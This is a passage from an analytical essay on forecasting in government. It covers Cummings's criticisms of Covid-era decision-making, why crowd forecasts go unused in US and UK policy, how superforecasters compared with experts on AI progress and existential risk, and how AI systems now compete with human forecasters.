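In May 2021, Cummings gave MPs his account of the pandemic's first months. According to Research Professional News' *PM's former adviser blames science assumptions and lack of data*, he said that until about mid-March everyone assumed there would be a single peak and herd immunity by September, so nobody saw the point of building up test and trace. He called the late lockdown a classic case of groupthink. He compared his colleague Ben Warner, a data scientist, to the scientist in the film *Independence Day* whose warnings everyone ignores.

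Part of Cummings's criticism fits the forecasting research well. He said officials had concentrated on epidemiological models and ignored reports from intensive care units that contradicted the models' assumptions. Recchia, a Cambridge researcher, thought it plausible that someone trained to look for evidence against their current prediction would have spotted the problem earlier.

But Cummings told the story afterwards, as a participant with his own reputation to protect. A dated probability from Warner, written down in February 2020, would be far better evidence, and the purpose of Cummings's proposal was to produce such records. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) concluded that he had a vision of government by data, got the chance to try it and "flunked it".

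The statistician Simon Wood has challenged the idea that the date of the lockdown was decisive. Working backwards from daily deaths, he estimated that infections had probably begun to fall before the full lockdown started on 24 March. His estimate depends on assumptions about how long people took to die after infection. People had begun to change their behaviour after the government's advice on 16 March. Even if Wood is right, earlier restrictions could have saved lives by stopping the growth at a lower peak. Scoring can't resolve this argument, because nobody can observe how many people would have died if the government had acted differently.

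The pandemic does not show that government should have listened to forecasters instead of experts. Recchia and colleagues found that experts predicted the pandemic's size better than the general public did, though both groups were overconfident. This is only a partial test, because the general public are not superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin's infectious-disease comparison is a closer test, and it found that experienced forecasters barely beat the average expert.

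The best case for the forecasters comes from Michael Story, a former member of the Good Judgment Project. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he recalls that superforecasters he knew reached useful conclusions early about masks, airborne transmission and the arrival of vaccines. This account relies on his memory of what his friends thought. He also says that most of these insights appeared on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings, and few in the forecasters' official entries on forecasting platforms.

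### Why accurate forecasts go unused

Several people who have tried to bring forecasting into government have concluded that accuracy is seldom what decision-makers lack. The former Treasury adviser recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and says a minister's private office would probably send back a memo containing a raw percentage because it was too technical. Senior officials often don't know which risks they should be asking about. In the adviser's experience, forecasts are most useful when two people in the same meeting discover theirs are 40 percentage points apart, and it hardly matters whose is 2% more accurate.

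Story also argues that tournaments need narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a certain date, while a leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. By the time somebody has thought of the right question, it may be too late to act on the answer. Story and the former Treasury adviser both work with the Swift Centre, which offers governments an alternative to tournaments, so they have an interest in this argument, though they have also seen more of these projects fail than most people have.

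The United States has the longest record of such failures. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a market in geopolitical events but cancelled it before trading began, after an outcry about betting on national security. The intelligence community's own prediction market ran from 2010 to 2020 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Yet Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that analysts cited crowd forecasts in only about two finished intelligence reports a year. IARPA, which started the market, is a research agency. No other office would take the market over permanently, and the money ran out. The Good Judgment Project's training material did circulate among analysts, but nobody interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like the project's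 in a finished report.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Fifteen pointed to bureaucratic politics, fourteen to decision-makers' lack of interest, and twelve to people not knowing how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and two mentioned distrust of an opaque method. These counts are rough, because they came mainly from answers to a question about how to make future programmes permanent, and an answer was counted under a heading if at least one of the three researchers thought it belonged there. Many of the interviewees also had earlier links to forecasting projects.

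Some of the interviews fit Cummings's theory about prestige almost exactly. One official could see why mid-level bureaucrats would be apprehensive, "because it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another pointed out that a crowd forecast gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's. But others thought the product wasn't much use. A former analyst had assumed the market was for bored people without a real job, and another interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

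Story finds the emphasis on bureaucratic politics self-serving, because it lets forecasters blame their customers. He often meets leaders keen to run a tournament and nearly always advises against it. The analysts who doubted the market's accuracy may also have been partly right. Mandel found that, in the study comparing the market with intelligence reports, the analysts' personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.

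Most of the officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed said they would prefer percentages to words, so a general dislike of numbers doesn't explain the failure either. On average, they put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74%, although "adopt" wasn't defined precisely enough for the question to be used in a forecasting tournament.

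In one State Department case, a clear and relevant forecast made little difference. In May 2015 Colombia suspended the aerial spraying of coca crops, citing the health risks of the weedkiller. The department's narcotics bureau then had to decide how much to spend on destroying the plants by hand and how much to hold back in case spraying resumed. For *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated the chance that Colombia would allow spraying again before its president's term ended in August 2018. They thought it unlikely. The bureau's director of programmes for the region said that the forecasts were useful but had limited effect because his staff already believed the same thing. If the forecasts had shown a high chance of spraying, the bureau would probably have spent less on manual work or chosen shorter projects.

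A better forecast is more useful when the decision is close. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a reserve costs $2 million and that being caught without one when spraying resumes costs $10 million. The reserve is worth keeping if the chance of resumption is above 20% ($2 million divided by $10 million). Improving the estimate from 15% to 25% would therefore change the decision, but improving it from 8% to 3% would not. The real bureau struggled to do this calculation because much of what it stood to gain or lose was political. It was still reasonable to ask for the forecast, since nobody could know beforehand that it would agree with the bureau's view.

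Cummings's own writing partly answers these objections. His clusters of narrow questions are meant to make forecasts relevant to large decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the US administration that took office in 2025, has a similar aim and proposes that the people who will use the forecasts help write the questions. Cummings would count officials' lack of interest as part of the problem, since they rarely suffer for being wrong and so have little reason to find out whether they are. But if scoring works only after the rebuilding of government he later called for, it is no longer the cheap reform he offered in 2015.

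Laura Gilbert, who used to work in Downing Street's data science team, has described resistance that Cummings would recognise. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) reports her telling a conference that policy experts had dismissed her models, and that such experts often rely on personal confidence instead of accuracy. The former Treasury adviser's obstacle was funding. The Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials both wanted forecasting workshops, but no outside funder would pay to get the work started.

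Sam Freedman, who advised Gove at the Department for Education in the same years as Cummings, doubts how well Cummings has absorbed the science he cites. In *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong* (2022), he describes Cummings's writing as a mixture of memorable phrases, brutal putdowns and "half-digested bits of science and philosophy".

Cummings's record in that department is a bigger problem for his argument. In PoliticsHome's *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state*, a former colleague recalls that nobody properly evaluated any policy either of them worked on there, because ministers introduced each one nationally without a pilot. The largest was the expansion of academies, state schools that run independently of local councils. Ministers had spent so much money and political capital arguing for academies that they couldn't consider that the schools might not work. Civil servants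 may well fear being scored, but here politicians and their advisers, including Cummings, had the most to lose from an honest test.

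## Whether superforecasting helps in forecasting AI progress

### Cummings's 2019 post

In March 2019, four months before he joined Johnson in Downing Street, Cummings wrote a blog post, *On the referendum #31*, about military procurement, nuclear accidents and artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. He called himself "extremely non-expert but interested" and mostly reported what better-informed people expected.

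Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had said some years earlier that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. Cummings doubted that Legg's odds had fallen since. But two physicists he counted among the smartest people he had ever spoken to thought AGI would probably need dozens of Nobel-worthy ideas. They expected the excitement about machine learning to plateau, as it had with quantum computing, and would bet on 50 to 80 years rather than 20. Cummings added charts from a survey of AI researchers and concluded that predictions about AGI were "all over the place".

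Cummings argued that even brilliant researchers often can't tell whether something has less than a 1% chance of happening or more like 20%. He took two examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

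These forecasts are weak evidence about experts in general. People remember them because they failed so badly, which means they can't show how often leading researchers are this wrong, or whether researchers usually expect too little progress. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on one in ten of the predictions they make with 90% confidence.

Cummings inferred from Fermi's mistake that people should be very careful and put more resources into reducing the risks of AI. That conclusion can hold even if experts aren't often wrong, because uncertainty can be a reason for caution. To use invented figures, suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 5%. Someone who finds a 1% chance and a 20% chance equally plausible should treat the chance as 10.5% and take the precaution. But if that person thinks 1% is nine times as plausible as 20%, the combined chance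 is only 2.9% and the precaution isn't worthwhile. The argument for caution therefore still depends on someone's estimate of how plausible the higher chance is.

In a passage of the post about managing large projects, Cummings wrote that Whitehall should "align incentives with predictive accuracy". He didn't recommend Tetlock's methods, though the post would have been a natural place to do so, and only a reader in the comments mentioned Tetlock.

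Cummings has since written about AI mainly as a question of power, including in a 2023 post on super-intelligence and in *AI and power* (2026). In the Q and A on his Substack, he argues that failing institutions will eventually meet a disaster involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, because a 1% chance each year is close to 100% in the long run. A constant yearly risk of 1% gives a 63% chance of disaster within one century and 95% within three, while a yearly risk of 0.1% gives less than 10% within a century. Judging the urgency therefore requires telling 1% from 0.1%, which is even harder than the judgement that, in 2019, he thought experts couldn't make.

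### Why AI is a hard case

The Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to start by asking how often similar events had happened. Nobody has built AGI, so forecasters have to choose what to compare it with. The physicists compared it with earlier scientific problems and expected decades. Forecasters who extend a trend will get a much earlier date. In 2019 Cummings quoted OpenAI's estimate that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, whereas Moore's law would have produced a 12-fold increase. He also quoted an analyst who thought the economy couldn't sustain that growth for more than another 3.5 to 10 years. The forecast depends far more on which trend forecasters choose, and when they expect it to end, than on how carefully they do the arithmetic.

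Feedback is also slow. The project's forecasters could learn from dozens of results in a year, but someone who predicted in 2019 that AGI was 50 years away must wait until 2069 for a score. Legg's original forecast can be scored much sooner, but a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens, so it can't show whether he has good judgement.

Informed people also disagree about what would count as AGI, and even about whether it has already arrived. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which could also match exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg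 Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. That November, Legg still treated minimal AGI as a future event. He had earlier given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and now provisionally put the chance of its arriving before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

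The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, got around this by asking forecasters whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Those answers can eventually be scored, but the forecasters had to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

A better approach is to ask many smaller questions with early deadlines, as Cummings suggested for Brexit. Forecasters can predict next year's test scores, the revenue of AI companies or how long a task AI can complete, and learn from the results before the larger question is settled. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recommended new tournaments about threats to human survival that would still hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy.

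A good general record isn't enough to show that superforecasting works for AI, so AI forecasts need a record of their own. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently biased.

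### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main test began in June 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, and gave them 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants worked through four stages, at first alone and later in teams, and tried to persuade one another. Correct predictions of human extinction can't be rewarded afterwards, so the organisers also paid people for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

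The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall results, which appear below with the tournament's figures for AI alone. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
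| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds. The format may partly explain this. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time they no longer remembered their reasoning well. Another had never seen people change their minds in that kind of comment thread and wanted to set up calls instead.

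The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, as did 19% of the superforecasters.

A figure such as 0.38% is much less precise than it looks, and the wording of the questions may affect it too. When the researchers asked the general public for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, but the researchers hadn't tested that.

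On the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups' equal overall accuracy hid a difference over AI. Both had underestimated its progress, but superforecasters had done so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
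| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the olympiad question is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 1.91, close to the worst possible, and the experts' 8.6% gets 1.67, which is also very bad.

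These four results should shift trust from superforecasters to experts on AI only modestly. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counting them as one, with a typical ratio, favours the experts by about 3 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

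On the climate questions, both superforecasters and experts expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts overestimated the improvement by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both hydrogen and AI, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

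Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

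The underestimates continued after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers made a worse mistake about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*.

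Some forecasts instead overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI. Four of the five settled by September were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The loudest predictions are bound to include many extreme ones, so this doesn't contradict Todd. He found that company leaders were a little too optimistic, and that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

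Todd's forecasts are a small example of the learning that Cummings hoped scoring would produce. In early 2025, Todd set many of his numbers halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He also didn't appreciate that on many tests a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. By his own account, he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts improved. He could do this only because he had written the numbers down and learned the results within months.

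### From short-range misses to long-range risk

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the tournament gives little reason to conclude that they also underestimated the danger. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers and their estimates of risk by 2100. The people most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. If two people expect the same things to happen by 2030 but disagree about 2100, events before 2030 will do little to settle their disagreement.

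How fast AI progresses is also a separate question from how dangerous it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a superforecaster sees an 80% chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will exist by 2100, and a 2.5% chance that it will cause one if it does. The overall risk is 2%. After seeing faster progress, the superforecaster might raise the 80% to nearly 100%, but the overall risk would rise only to about 2.5%. To reach the AI experts' 12%, the superforecaster would have to change their mind about how dangerous such systems are.

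That calculation assumes that fast progress doesn't make AI more dangerous. If fast progress leaves people less time to learn to control powerful systems, the 2.5% should rise too. The misses matter more for early dates, because a low estimate of the risk by 2030 may depend largely on the belief that powerful AI won't exist by then. The superforecasters' 1% for Bostrom's announcement is now quite suspect for the same reason.

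A government can also prepare for several outcomes without deciding exactly how likely each one is. Aldane (2026) reports in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that the Government Office for Science has developed five possible futures for officials to test their plans against. Short-range forecasts would complement these scenarios. If officials attached dated questions to each one, they could see which scenario the world was starting to resemble.

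### Machine forecasters and the scoring of government

AI has become good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

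The Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, compares people and machines on the same current questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's own AI entry came 37th in summer 2025 and 33rd in spring 2026. Systems from specialist companies did better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a system from Preseen, a company he works with, came third that spring. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest. They finished first and second in September, the first time AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

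Professional forecasters can still compete with the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 a year earlier. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so this was a tie, though it doesn't prove that the teams were equal. The four best individual forecasters were all human. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best, which suggests that averaging forecasts without regard to quality can reduce accuracy.

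These contests mostly involve short-range questions. Metaculus cites, as typical of its spring round, a question about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A machine's forecast for AGI in 2050 takes as long to check as a person's.

For ordinary government business, though, the fall in the cost of forecasting matters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A department can now afford to ask dozens of narrow questions about each project and repeat them whenever circumstances change. It can also get a forecast from an AI system, which has no job to lose if ministers cancel the project.

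Machine forecasts would also make officials' scores fairer. Suppose one official averages 0.40 on hard questions where a machine scores 0.50, and another averages 0.10 on easy questions where the machine scores 0.06. Only the first official beat the machine, although the second has a much better (lower) score. Without a benchmark like this, officials could improve their scores by choosing easy questions.

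A machine with only public information can't account for the unannounced resignation of a contractor's chief engineer. The department could give it internal documents, but then the officials who write them could influence the forecast, and they may want to protect a project.

Somebody still has to decide what to ask. Ministers choosing between policies need conditional forecasts, meaning estimates of what will happen under each one, and Alexander lists these among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. Even with cheaper forecasts, nobody can score the predictions for policies that ministers reject.

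Machine forecasts do not make officials more willing to record their own predictions. A department could buy one for every project it runs and still not know which of its staff have good judgement, which was a large part of what Cummings wanted scoring to reveal.
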